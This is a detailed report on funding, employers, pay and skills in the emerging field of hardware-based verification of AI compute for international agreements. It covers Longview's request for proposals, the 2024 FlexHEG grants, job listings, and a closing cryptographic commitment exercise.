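One unusually detailed public offer came from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for five kinds of work:

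- designs and prototypes, such as location checks and devices that limit how fast data can leave a server
- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit existing GPUs
- attempts to break new and existing security mechanisms
- a *focused research organisation*, a body with full-time staff and a fixed technical goal, to build FlexHEG
- workshops and conferences

Longview gave the same range, $2 million to $10 million, for seeding the research organisation alone. Unless it expected to find more money, that one award could have used up the whole budget.

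The request was most specific about location checks. A prototype already existed, but it relied on the server's CPU, which the owner controls. Longview wanted someone to make the GPU sign the challenge itself, or to build an encrypted channel between the GPU and the landmark servers. It asked for accuracy within about 100 to 500 km and suggested cutting the delay to under 5 ms. The two targets are consistent, because 5 ms of unexplained delay adds 500 km to the distance bound calculated from signal speed in fibre.

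Longview required proposals to apply to current hardware, specifically leading Nvidia GPUs, and preferred firmware updates and add-on parts to anything that needed a new chip. It wanted mechanisms that would be ready within one to five years and could scale to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It strongly preferred open publication of code and designs. Companies could also apply, and Longview would not take shares in return for funding.

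Applicants also had to name the class of adversary they meant to stop. Longview believes that a verifier can check ordinary companies without special hardware, and probably can't prevent an openly hostile state from tampering with such hardware. On that view, the work most worth funding is aimed at adversaries who cheat covertly.

Suppose a hardware-security researcher wanted to remove the prototype's reliance on the CPU. The application would have gone like this:

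1. The researcher sends an expression of interest of at most 300 words, saying who they are and what they might work on. Longview recommended spending less than an hour on it.
2. Longview aims to reply within a month. If it likes the idea, it helps to develop the plan and may introduce collaborators, including the people who built the first prototype. Applicants it turns down at this stage get no feedback.
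3. The researcher writes a full application, which has to explain how the results will reach industry and how the team will publish them.
4. Longview aims to decide within three months.

Longview accepted applicants from any country, and they didn't have to belong to an organisation. But someone who applied on the 6 June deadline and took a month to complete the full application might not have had an answer until November. Longview reviewed applications as they arrived and said it might decide much faster, but an independent researcher would have needed another income while waiting.

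### What Longview's request led to

There appears to be no public list of the grants that followed. Longview Philanthropy reports in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that it directed over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects across all its causes, and that it helped "catalyze" the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. It sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, which lets those funds support confidential projects. Its public fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants, but Longview describes these as funding work on AI policy, model evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

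Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the $2 million to $10 million Longview awarded, or what the money funded. Some later research closely matches the request, but that doesn't show who paid for it. For example, Longview asked for sensors that distinguish training from inference by a chip's power use, and Kimpson demonstrated one in 2026. Confidentiality is reasonable for some security work, but it makes it hard to judge whether the request succeeded.

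### The FlexHEG grants of 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the grants in an earlier round from three donors: Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer; the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found; and Blake Borgeson. They expected to give $4.1 million in total, slightly above the planned range of $1 million to $4 million.

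Four advisers estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar. The donors decided how much weight to give each adviser, and software combined the estimates into suggested amounts, which the donors could adjust. The system favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable, which suits a new field where experts disagree about what will work.

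The recommended grants, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
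| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
| Mila, a Canadian AI institute | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |

These were recommendations, and the fund warned that practical problems might prevent some payments. Companies would receive about three quarters of the money, nearly all of it from Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute's $1 million would go only to universities and non-profits.

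Most of the awards were for "general support", so recipients could spend the money on wages, equipment or anything else they needed. This flexibility helps a start-up whose plans may change after a failed prototype, but it also makes results hard to trace to a grant. Amodo has since started research on network taps and TamperSec has advertised for engineers, which are signs of progress but not finished devices.

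### British and American research agencies

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has more to spend. It commissioned the FlexHEG reports and pays for Keystone, the project to prove properties of the software that serves language models. Its newer programmes mostly deal with related problems.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), published on 10 February, is part of a £49.8 million programme to help AI agents deal safely with each other when their owners don't trust one another. The call offered each team £100,000 to £3 million for three to 18 months, possibly renewable, and ARIA expected to fund 11 to 21 teams and research centres. ARIA wants several tools, including one that turns the record of what a program did into a short, convincing statement. This is close to proving what a model computed, so a cryptographer who works on AI verification would have a good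 case for applying. ARIA also wants research on new physical ways to establish trust, which might suit a hardware engineer.

Applicants to the programme may not have to wait for another call. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes applications as open continuously and reviewed each quarter, with one cut-off on 31 October 2026. ARIA also pays for much smaller studies. In a procurement plan, ARIA (2025) set aside £200,000 for about ten three-month projects in the same area, or roughly £20,000 each. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* lists one at the University of Cambridge on supply-chain data that anyone can check cryptographically, which has an obvious use in tracking chips.

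In the United States, the funded programme closest to this work is AI Forge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run together. It offers university-led teams access to frontier-scale computing and models. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets out three research areas (understanding how models reach their decisions, keeping them under control, and making them robust to attack), which don't include checking how a rival uses its chips.

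However, the programme overlaps somewhat with verification research. One of its challenges is to keep a reliable record of a system's origins, so that an official can find out exactly what is running and what has changed. DARPA suggests cryptographic signatures and reproducible training, both of which verification researchers already study. A university team could build a useful component under AI Forge, but it would be protecting the government's own AI systems, whose owner wouldn't be trying to deceive the team.

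### Proposals for public money

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government to pay for verification directly. In a report from autumn 2026, it proposes an AI Verification Consortium that CAISI and industry would lead together. The consortium would give grants, set deadlines for the technology, provide shared hardware and run prize competitions. IFP separately recommends giving CAISI a budget of at least $84 million a year, which would cover much more than verification.

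The proposal for shared hardware addresses the high cost of equipment. IFP puts the price of one leading AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack at over $3 million. A single rack would have cost nearly three quarters of the total 2024 FlexHEG grants. An enclosure engineer may also need to destroy chips to test a tamper response. IFP estimates that an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and it wants AI companies to donate equipment.

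Britain has already funded a different kind of hardware testbed. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, the Scaling Inference Lab has £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from a government department. The lab is meant to give start-ups a place to show that their new AI hardware works. Verification teams instead need access to the chips that dominate the market, and permission to tamper with them.

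In the simpler of the two kinds of prize IFP proposes, a donor would specify a problem, such as making cryptographic proofs that take less computation, and pay whoever solved it. The ZPrize competitions are a good precedent. They distributed over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, and the average speed-up ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times. But entrants would get no hardware and would have to cover their own costs until they won. A cryptographer with a university salary can take that risk more easily than a start-up that has to buy servers.

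The larger contest would work like this:

1. AI companies and governments suggest agreements that they might one day want, such as a rule that a cluster may answer questions but not train new models.
2. Teams propose ways to verify them, and judges choose the best.
3. Each chosen team gets a development budget and a small cluster, using less than a megawatt of power, on which it runs real AI workloads.
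4. The teams make mock agreements and check each other's clusters.
5. The organisers award prizes to teams that cheat without getting caught, or that prove another team cheated.

Such a contest would test whole systems against opponents with a reason to defeat them, which small research projects rarely do. It would also be expensive. To fill most of a megawatt, a team would need about seven racks of 72 GPUs, worth over $20 million in total at IFP's price. IFP concedes that no such contest could reproduce the efforts of a hostile state's intelligence service.

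None of this appears to have public funding yet. IFP wrote in autumn 2026 that no organisation had a mandate to get verification technology ready in time. The consortium was therefore still an idea, as were the testbeds, simpler prizes and pilot data centre that IFP wanted it to organise. Lucid Computing and others were developing the larger contest.

IFP also calls for a DARPA programme to build complete prototypes, modelled on Project Vela, through which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. For the underlying science, IFP points to the NSF's X-Labs initiative, which has $1.5 billion over a decade for organisations working on problems that universities and companies can't easily solve. Verification projects could compete for that money without a new decision by Congress, but the NSF has not reserved any of it for them.

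Two proposals from 2025 overlap with IFP's plan. The programme to build a FlexHEG prototype for about $30 million over three years dates from 11 August 2025, according to the Institute for Progress's *David 'davidad' Dalrymple*. Dalrymple, its co-author, is a programme director at ARIA but wrote in a personal capacity. In June, Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, had proposed a research consortium under DARPA and the NSF with hardware security as one of its priorities, along with a fellowship costing about $40 million a year. AI Forge also brings together agencies, universities and AI companies, but hardware security isn't one of its three research areas.

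Kraprayoon also suggested *advance market commitments*, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops one that meets an agreed specification. This might attract companies that won't build a device for a treaty nobody has signed. But the government would have to write the specification in advance, and engineers don't yet agree on the design of something as basic as a network tap.

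### One large programme or many small grants

IFP warned in a 2025 essay that a disconnected collection of academic grants would produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to frontier hardware. A FlexHEG device only works if the enclosure, the processor and the rule-checking software fit together, so someone has to coordinate the teams. Small grants have an advantage at an earlier stage, because a donor can back several kinds of enclosure before anyone knows which will survive an attack. The 2024 round of $4.1 million was sensible for that stage but too small to pay for the whole device.

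If an engineer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $4.1 million pays for about 16 person-years of work and $10 million pays for 40. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the parts of a FlexHEG device would take from 42 to a little over 90 person-years. At the same cost per engineer, IFP's $30 million would pay for 120 person-years, or fewer if some of the money went on hardware. Longview's offer to seed a research organisation was therefore realistic as a start, but its hope of working devices within two to three years probably depended on other donors contributing.

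The source of the money can also affect whether a rival trusts the result. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement might make other countries less confident in the technology. It accepts that risk because it thinks speed matters more, and because only the government may be able to persuade leading AI companies to cooperate closely. This argument is strong for a location check, which the United States would mainly use to enforce its own export rules, but weaker for a device that Chinese engineers would have to accept in their own data centres.

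### Investors and customers

Private investors can provide more money than donors have when a product has customers. In August 2026, a single start-up, Attestable, raised a $20 million seed round, nearly five times the size of the FlexHEG round. Investors want a share of a company that will grow, so the company needs customers who will pay for verification before any treaty exists.

IFP compares AI services to used cars before the odometer, when buyers couldn't tell how worn a car was and were reluctant to pay for a good one. Customers who can't tell whether they are getting the advertised model are in the same position, so an honest provider might pay for a way to prove it. According to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, Lucid sells this kind of evidence about where and how a workload ran, including whether data stayed in a particular country. Chipmakers and cloud companies fund confidential computing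 through sales to customers with private data, and GeoComply already sells location checks. If the Chip Security Act passes, exporters would have to pay for some form of chip verification.

Commercial demand doesn't cover everything a treaty would need. A hospital that rents a server has little reason to pay for a device that would survive months of attack by the government that owns the building. Investors will also often prefer to keep designs secret, but a rival state would want to inspect them. Longview was willing to give companies grants without taking shares, which was one way around this. A start-up could use the money for the parts of its product that a treaty needs and customers don't.

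Under a government contract, the agency normally sets the goals and schedule, and can restrict sensitive work to citizens or people with a security clearance. For example, IFP wants American intelligence agencies to help attack its pilot data centre, and a foreign engineer would be unlikely to join that team. Classified results would also be hard to show to the other side in a treaty.

### How much depends on a few donors

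IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures. At $250,000 a year each, they would cost $12.5 million a year. Together, the 2024 FlexHEG round and Longview's 2025 request would pay for all of them for six to 14 months.

These sums leave out employers such as Nvidia, private grants, and any related work supported by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or the UK's AI Security Institute, so they aren't a total for the field. Tallinn provided two thirds of the FlexHEG round and between 82% and 97% of each award to a company. Without his share, the three companies' awards would have totaled about $333,000. The companies may have had other income, but a project that depended on one of these grants could have ended if Tallinn had changed his mind.

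Short grants make it hard for employers to offer long contracts. TamperSec's $461,000 would pay three engineers for about seven months at the cost assumed above, if the company bought no equipment. ARIA's call offers at most 18 months of funding at a time. Longview Philanthropy investigates again before it renews a grant, so good progress improves a team's chances of another year but doesn't guarantee it. Petrie and Aarne's plan for an accurate record of a chip's computations would take a team of eight about three years, twice as long as ARIA's longest award.

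Someone considering a job on such a team should ask how many months of funding it has, how many donors provide it, and when they will decide on renewal. If a grant ends, a university may be able to move a researcher to another project, and a start-up may have income from sales. An engineer who builds network taps for a treaty has fewer alternatives than one who locates chips for exporters, because nobody is required to buy the taps yet.

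## Who hires and for which jobs

In 2026 Amodo Design, the engineering company recommended for the largest of the 2024 FlexHEG grants, invited applications for seven kinds of verification work. Amodo's *AI Verification* lists leadership, governance research, technical writing, and software, machine-learning, firmware and electrical engineering. Applicants explain why they would be useful rather than choosing a post, and Amodo works out where they might fit. The jobs are in Sheffield or London, with flexible hours, some remote working and 35 days' holiday, but Amodo gives no salary or contract length.

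Amodo's engineers build proofs of concept and prototypes of whole verification systems, and its staff also advise governments and AI developers that want to use them. Its open call may partly be a way to collect good candidates for later, so it doesn't prove that the company had seven vacancies.

### Engineering companies and start-ups

Amodo advertised for a *Field specialist* on 8 June 2026, a technical lead in AI hardware security based in Sheffield or London. The person would talk to AI companies, researchers and funders about what they need to verify, turn those needs into engineering plans, and lead the engineers who carry them out. Amodo wants a strong grounding in electronic engineering, physics or a similar field, experience of building hardware, and the ability to explain it to non-engineers. It doesn't ask for a particular degree or number of years' experience. Experience with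 FPGAs, secure enclaves or managing engineers helps.

Start-ups tend to hire for narrower jobs. TamperSec, for example, has sought two engineers and a business developer. Lucid Computing has advertised at least four posts on the effective altruism opportunities board, a website that lists jobs its editors consider socially valuable:

- Lucid Computing's *Member of Technical Staff*, in San Francisco or London, is for a systems programmer who can write Rust, C, C++ or Go and explain the results to customers and regulators.
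- A network engineer would work on Lucid's software in the same two cities.
- Lucid Computing's *Hardware Engineer*, advertised in August 2026 for San Francisco, involves attestation, trusted execution and work with chipmakers on security.
- In September 2026, Lucid Computing also sought a head of physical and operational security for its testbed, in San Francisco or London.

All four jobs are full-time, and the listings don't include pay. The job board uses AI to write its summaries, so applicants should check the details with Lucid.

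The September post is unusual because the employee would have to defend equipment against the institute that houses it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the 18-month project behind the post. Lucid will fit verification devices to two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will run real workloads. The institute's *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, will then try to fake attestations, falsify power readings, move the GPUs without detection and tamper with the hardware. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance.

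The security lead would write threat models and inspection methods, and oversee the installation. More employers may soon need people who can do this. Lucid cites a status report in which Amodo says that work on physically securing verification systems, and on ensuring that network taps are correctly installed, is not on track. Amodo also reports that nobody has begun red-teaming the systems that re-run workloads.

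### The Singapore AI Safety Hub

The effective altruism job board also listed the most senior technical job of 2026 that was entirely about verification, *Verification Lead* at the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a non-profit. The job was full-time and could be done remotely or from London, San Francisco or Singapore. Applications closed on 30 September 2026. A longer version of the listing on another job site limited the location to Britain and Singapore.

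In that version, the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) asks for a lead to decide which technical ideas are worth pursuing, build prototypes, manage engineers and explain the trade-offs to policymakers. The prototypes might include algorithms for re-running AI workloads, inference software and screens for demonstrations to visitors. Candidates need strong engineering or security skills, expertise in a relevant field such as cryptography or AI infrastructure, and experience leading technical work. SASH also lists electrical engineering, particularly for instruments that monitor networks. Few people will have all these skills, and SASH also expects the lead to draw on outside specialists.

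SASH describes itself more fully in a separate advertisement, *Head of Operations*, which closed on 8 October 2026. It began in early 2025 as a local community organisation and in December 2025 started to become an international research organisation. It had since grown from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to ten, and expected to reach 20 within a few months. Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, is mainly based in London and previously worked at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

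SASH says it built the first portable device that demonstrates inference verification, and that it has shown the device to officials and AI company employees in the United States, China, Europe and Singapore. Those meetings could matter as much as the engineering, because so few people in China work on verification. Engineers who want to work directly on verification have few other employers to choose from.

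### Universities and think tanks

Oxford advertised a job in verification before SASH existed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sought a *Postdoctoral Researcher* for a two-year project on classifying and verifying workloads, with applications closing on 15 November 2024. The project would examine how computing hardware could monitor what chips are used for while protecting privacy. The researcher would set the agenda for technical governance research and advise doctoral students. The salary was £38,674 to £46,913 a year. Someone who started in early 2025 would finish the contract in early 2027.

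Oxford now also has a Hardware AI Governance Lab, which brings together specialists in chip design and AI policy. It plans to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and build early prototypes later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page for the lab names 16 people. Two co-directors and a research lead run the lab, and the other 13 are affiliates (eight researchers, two faculty members and three doctoral students). Affiliates commonly have a main post or studentship elsewhere, so the list doesn't necessarily represent 16 paid jobs at the lab.

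Think tanks hire people to work on verification as one part of a broader subject. RAND, which published the working paper by Baker and colleagues, advertised RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) on 3 April. The resident would study AI security threats, follow new laws and write for policymakers. The preferred location was Washington, but candidates could also work from four other American cities or remotely. RAND required technical knowledge of AI systems and computing infrastructure, together with one of the following for the junior grade:

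- a PhD in a relevant field such as public policy, economics or law
- a master's degree and three years' experience
- a bachelor's degree and five years' experience

The senior grade requires three more years of experience in each case. RAND considered eligibility for a US security clearance an advantage but didn't require it.

A resident might not work on verification at all, because the same RAND centre also covers subjects such as synthetic organisms that could threaten human life. RAND also employs people who build hardware. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes a RAND fellow who researched hardware-enabled mechanisms and the verification of agreements, and is now starting to build and test prototypes of secure computing equipment.

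The work of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is more closely tied to export controls. In 2025, its *Researchers / Senior Researchers* roles covered chip smuggling, technical ways to stop it, and mechanisms that could support international verification. IAPS presents this work as a way to strengthen the American lead in AI and manage geopolitical risks. People who mainly want to build something China would accept may want to ask how the two aims fit together on a particular project.

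The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is explicit about its political aim and wants candidates for its *Technical Governance Researcher* job to broadly agree that the world needs an "Off Switch for AI". The job is in Berkeley and requires no degree. MIRI is most interested in people who know AI hardware, have worked in policy, or have broad knowledge of AI safety, and it may sponsor visas for especially promising candidates.

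Some of the work is coordination. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought a programme manager for hardware-based compute governance. The manager would lead work on a handbook or action plan, track related projects, and become someone policymakers and companies consulted. FLI wanted project management experience and technical ability, including familiarity with how developers train and run AI models.

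### Chipmakers, AI developers and governments

Chipmakers and AI developers employ people with many of the same skills, though for commercial reasons. Fractile, a British company founded in 2022, designs chips to run AI models faster. Its *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted on 21 July, is a permanent job for a security engineer in London or Bristol. In 2025 the American chip company Rivos advertised for a *Confidential Compute Systems Engineer* at any of four American sites. The engineer would write software and firmware to protect customers' data on a shared machine and help enable trusted execution environments.

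OpenAI has hired for two related teams. Its *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, a remote job in the United States, is on a team that handles cryptography and secret keys at large scale. Its *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, in San Francisco, uses confidential computing to keep customers' data private "even from OpenAI". To convince customers of this privacy, a company has to give them evidence about its own machines, as a prover would under a treaty. The job is to protect customers' data, though, and a treaty inspector would also want to know whether the company was training a forbidden model.

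Government is the weakest part of the job market. There is no AI treaty to verify, and no public body appears to have advertised a post specifically for verifying one. The closest public-sector equivalent so far is the red-team work at Lucid's host institute. Export enforcement would also need staff if the Chip Security Act passed. Government advertisements that mention "verification" may be using the word in its common software engineering sense of testing that a system does what it should.

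### Two working weeks

Amodo and MIRI describe the work in some detail in their job advertisements, which probably leave out the dull parts. Nobody in these jobs appears to have published a diary of an ordinary week.

An Amodo engineer generally has one main project and helps with one or two smaller ones. According to Amodo's *Firmware Engineer*, projects typically last two to eight months, and most teams have about four people, though some have more than ten. Amodo prefers to get something working quickly and then improve it. Its Sheffield office has a workshop for electrical and mechanical work.

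A new field specialist begins with analysis. Amodo has a set method for getting from a worry about AI to a piece of equipment, and the specialist practises it in the first weeks under senior staff. Applied to the network taps, it might go like this:

1. Imagine several ways in which AI could develop. In one of them, two states race because neither can tell whether the other is training a more powerful model.
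2. Find a point where somebody could prevent the bad outcome, and write a better ending. Here, both states agree to stop large training runs.
3. Turn that agreement into a claim about AI systems, such as "this data centre only answered questions in March".
4. Turn the claim into an engineering problem: how to fingerprint all outgoing traffic without revealing it.
5. Sketch how a solution would reach real data centres, including who would pay for it and who would install it.
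6. Write a specification, for example the traffic speed that the device has to handle.
7. Combine the sketch and the specification into a work plan.
8. Build a prototype, write a white paper or start a company, depending on the plan.

In the same week, the specialist might join a call to find out what a funder or an AI lab wants. The job suits an engineer who likes debating what to build before starting work on it.

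A researcher at MIRI spends most days reading and writing, with several meetings a week. The researcher might answer an American agency's public request for comments, study how another industry manages risk, write a report on the weaknesses of an AI company's safety policy, or prepare a briefing for officials. MIRI also lists some technical work, such as designing tests of AI models or benchmarking chips.

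An engineer at Amodo can usually find out within months whether a device works, while a policy researcher may never learn whether a briefing changed anyone's mind.

### Pay and contracts

Few employers that build verification technology publish what they pay. Policy organisations and universities are more open about it.

| Post | Date | Contract | Advertised annual pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
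| Amodo, field specialist | 8 June 2026 | Not stated | €60,000 on a job site, possibly an estimate |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub, verification lead | Closed 30 September 2026 | Full-time, length not stated | Not stated |
| SASH, head of operations | Closed 8 October 2026 | Length not stated | $125,000–175,000 or more |
| Lucid Computing, hardware engineer | August 2026 | Full-time, length not stated | Not stated |
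| RAND, AI policy resident | 3 April 2026 | Three years, renewable | $110,900–183,300 |
| MIRI, technical governance researcher | Open, no deadline | Length not stated | $120,000–200,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, workload verification | Closed 15 November 2024 | Two years | £38,674–46,913 |
| Fractile, security engineer | 21 July 2026 | Permanent | Not stated |

The SASH figure is for running the organisation and may be a poor guide to what its engineers earn. A year earlier, Singapore AI Safety Hub advertised for an *Executive Director*, then the top job, at S$120,000 to S$150,000 (very roughly US$94,000 to $117,000), so pay there seems to have risen along with the organisation's ambitions.

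Oxford pays much less than the American non-profits. TSG Lab's *Vacancies* lists a two-year Oxford post in AI and risk that closed on 8 April 2026 and offered £49,119 to £58,265. That is about a quarter more than the 2024 verification post, though the jobs may differ in seniority. The top of that range would match MIRI's lowest salary only if a pound were worth more than two dollars.

RAND has made its resident posts more secure. In 2025, the *AI Policy Research Resident* was a one-year appointment, renewable for up to three years, with longer employment possible. The 2026 version starts with three years. The top of the pay range fell from $246,600 to $183,300, but the two advertisements cover different grades, so this doesn't necessarily mean a pay cut. Technical posts can pay less. In November 2025, RAND offered $88,000 to $145,200 for a fixed-term post as a technical AI policy research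 scientist in Washington.

An employer with varied work can offer some security even without a permanent contract. Amodo also works on projects unrelated to AI, including drone-mounted imaging equipment and new motors. If money for verification ran out, it might be able to move its engineers to other work, which a start-up with one product couldn't do. The company says it has doubled in size every year since its founding in 2023, which is encouraging, but a firm growing that fast needs a steady supply of new projects to keep everyone employed.

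### Publishing and getting things into use

Employees of a university or policy institute usually have the best chance of publishing under their own names. RAND residents write policy briefs and research reports, and applicants must submit a writing sample. But a manager at MIRI reviews work before publication and keeps the team's output consistent with the institute's wider goals. A researcher there whose findings weakened the case for an off switch would want to know how that review works. Projects that need a security clearance can restrict publication much more.

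Engineers at companies don't always have to keep their work secret. Amodo published a first test of *memory wipes*, which clear a chip's memory so that an operator can't hide data there. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, links to the test. Lucid has agreed to publish its testbed results even if the red team breaks everything. This commitment is stronger than a general promise of openness because Lucid and the institute set the rules before either knows the outcome. An engineer should still ask about work for private clients, who may want confidentiality.

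Work at OpenAI and the chipmakers is the closest to large-scale use. OpenAI's privacy engineers build features for ChatGPT, so their code could reach customers soon after they finish it. They have much less influence over whether anyone uses the same technology to check OpenAI.

Lucid offers a smaller step towards deployment, with work on live servers while somebody tries to cheat. Lucid notes that 16 GPUs are far from a frontier cluster, and that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000 chips. At Amodo and SASH, the immediate product is usually a prototype or demonstration. The Oxford lab is at an even earlier stage, turning governance ideas into hardware designs.

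Policy researchers work furthest from the equipment but can still affect what gets installed. For example, CSET's comparison of location checks could help officials decide which methods to accept under the Chip Security Act. If officials followed it, a few researchers would have influenced more data centres than any prototype has so far.

### How many people do this work

In early 2026, Cankaya described the field as "still tiny" and short of talent and money in *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Staff pages and author lists allow a rough estimate of the field's size.

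Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish appear in a second. The same method works with two lists of names. The first list is the Oxford lab's page, which has $n_1 = 16$ people. The second has the $n_2 = 11$ people who wrote three proposals for verification systems: four for the FlexHEG overview, two for MIRI's 2024 report, and five for the proposal by Cankaya and colleagues. Three people, Petrie, Thiergart and Cankaya, are on both lists, so $m = 3$.

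Since the page includes three of the 11 authors, it might cover a little over a quarter of the field. A standard formula that corrects for small samples gives

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{17 \times 12}{4} - 1 = 50.$$

This estimate matches the Institute for Progress's figure of barely 50 people, but the exact agreement is luck. If the two lists had shared two people, the estimate would be 67, and if they had shared four, it would be about 40. The lists contain 24 different people, which is the only firm minimum.

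The method also assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make someone more likely to appear on the other. Oxford probably chooses affiliates partly because they have written about verification, so the estimate may be too low. The estimate misses engineers who build devices and publish nothing. But some of the people it counts, such as professors of chip design, may spend only a small part of their time on AI governance.

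Counting jobs therefore requires different evidence. The figures below are guesses at the number of full-time-equivalent jobs at the employers discussed above.

| Employer | Evidence | Full-time equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford's hardware lab | Three people run it, perhaps alongside other work | 1–3 |
| SASH | Ten staff, divided between research and other programmes | 3–5 |
| Amodo | One to three teams of the usual size | 4–12 |
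| Lucid | Two founders and up to four recruits | 2–6 |
| RAND, IAPS and MIRI | One to three people at each | 3–9 |
| TamperSec | At least one person and up to three recruits | 1–4 |
| Total | | 14–39 |

The total leaves out the cryptographers who prove what models computed, the analysts who study chip smuggling, and everyone who works on confidential computing for a chipmaker or cloud company. Including them would make it much larger, but most of them wouldn't describe their job as AI verification.

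The field is so small that one employer's hiring plans can change the job market. SASH intended to add about ten people within a few months. If half of them worked on verification, the number of full-time posts would grow by 13% to 36%.

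## The skills the projects required and the routes in

SASH's verification lead would have to cover several disciplines, but the five projects mostly relied on people who knew one discipline well and had learned enough of another to work with its specialists.

### What each project needed

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the authors' backgrounds and the technical content of the work. "Much" means the project depended on specialists, "some" means standard methods from the discipline were enough, and "little" means the authors could mostly ignore the discipline.

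| Project | Cryptography | Hardware security | Machine-learning systems | Networking | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip location verification | Some | Some | Little | Much | Much |
| Attestation on AI chips | Some | Much | Some | Little | Some |
| Cryptographic proof of training and inference | Much | Little | Much | Little | Little |
| FlexHEG | Some | Much | Much | Some | Much |
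| Network taps | Some | Much | Some | Much | Some |

All five projects use cryptographic hashes or signatures, but only the work on proofs required anyone to invent new cryptography. In the other projects, engineers fit standard methods to their equipment. For example, Cankaya and colleagues calculated that twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit could process about 410 Gbit/s, which is more than their example data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out. The circuits would take up about 13% of an FPGA that costs roughly $4,000. An engineer can do this calculation without knowing much of the mathematics behind the hash.

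Hardware security matters in every project except the proofs, whose main advantage is that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's hardware. Only FlexHEG needs someone who can build a mesh that detects drilling, only the taps need an expert in fibre optics, and only location checks depend heavily on export law.

A team can usually divide two disciplines between two people, but someone needs to know both when a mistake would look correct to each specialist. For example, an FPGA engineer might reasonably hash each packet by itself, and a machine-learning engineer might reasonably send one token per packet. Together, these choices would let the verifier guess every token.

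To choose where to place a tap, an engineer also has to know both what the network equipment can handle and what a training run sends between its chips. According to Baker and colleagues, links between servers carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, while a chip's own connections carry terabytes per second. A tap close to the chip would reveal more but would be very difficult to install. Fast proofs require cryptography and GPU programming, and Solberg did both alone.

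Statistics isn't in the table because it isn't a separate job in any of the projects, but most of them depend on it. A good statistician could help any project that samples records or has to limit false alarms, such as one that detects stolen model weights.

After the Berkeley workshop, Cankaya published a list of the people the field needs:

- *Engineers and scientists*: FPGA engineers, data-centre network engineers, experts in silicon photonics (optical components on chips), analogue and mixed-signal engineers, cryptographers, formal verification researchers, machine-learning systems engineers, cybersecurity and hardware-security specialists, people who build hardware for high-frequency trading, and independent hackers.
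- *Business people*: founders, sales staff, investors, incubators, public grant-makers and established companies that might add a product.
- *Policy people*: technology policy researchers, veterans of arms control, diplomats, and people who know the Chinese AI world.
- *Funding and operations*: donors, fundraisers and programme managers.

The technical part of the list leans towards network taps, which Cankaya works on. It omits statisticians and the mechanical engineers needed for tamper-proof enclosures, and it doesn't rank the professions. Amodo's status report gives some idea of where the shortages are. According to Lucid Computing's summary of the report, the algorithms for re-running workloads have advanced significantly, but almost everything else needed to deploy them has not. A newcomer who can secure a server room may therefore be more useful now than one who can improve a replay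 algorithm.

### What to learn from a neighbouring discipline

Someone from outside *cryptography* should understand hashes, commitments, signatures and certificates well enough to see how people misuse them. A good test is to find the flaw in a simple commitment. Suppose a lab records each hour of the day as either "training" or "inference", hashes the day's 24 entries together, and sends the hash to a verifier. There are only $2^{24}$ possible logs, or about 16.8 million. A laptop that computes a million hashes per second can try them all in about 17 seconds, so the verifier can recover the secret log.

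The lab can prevent this by adding a random number:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m).$$

Here $m$ is the log, $r$ is a new 256-bit random number that the lab keeps secret until the verifier challenges it, and $c$ is the hash the lab sends. The learner should find the attack without help, then explain why $r$ has to change every day. If the lab reused $r$, one challenge would reveal it and the verifier could search for the logs from all the other days. The learner should also explain why the lab can't later choose a different $r$ to fit a false log.

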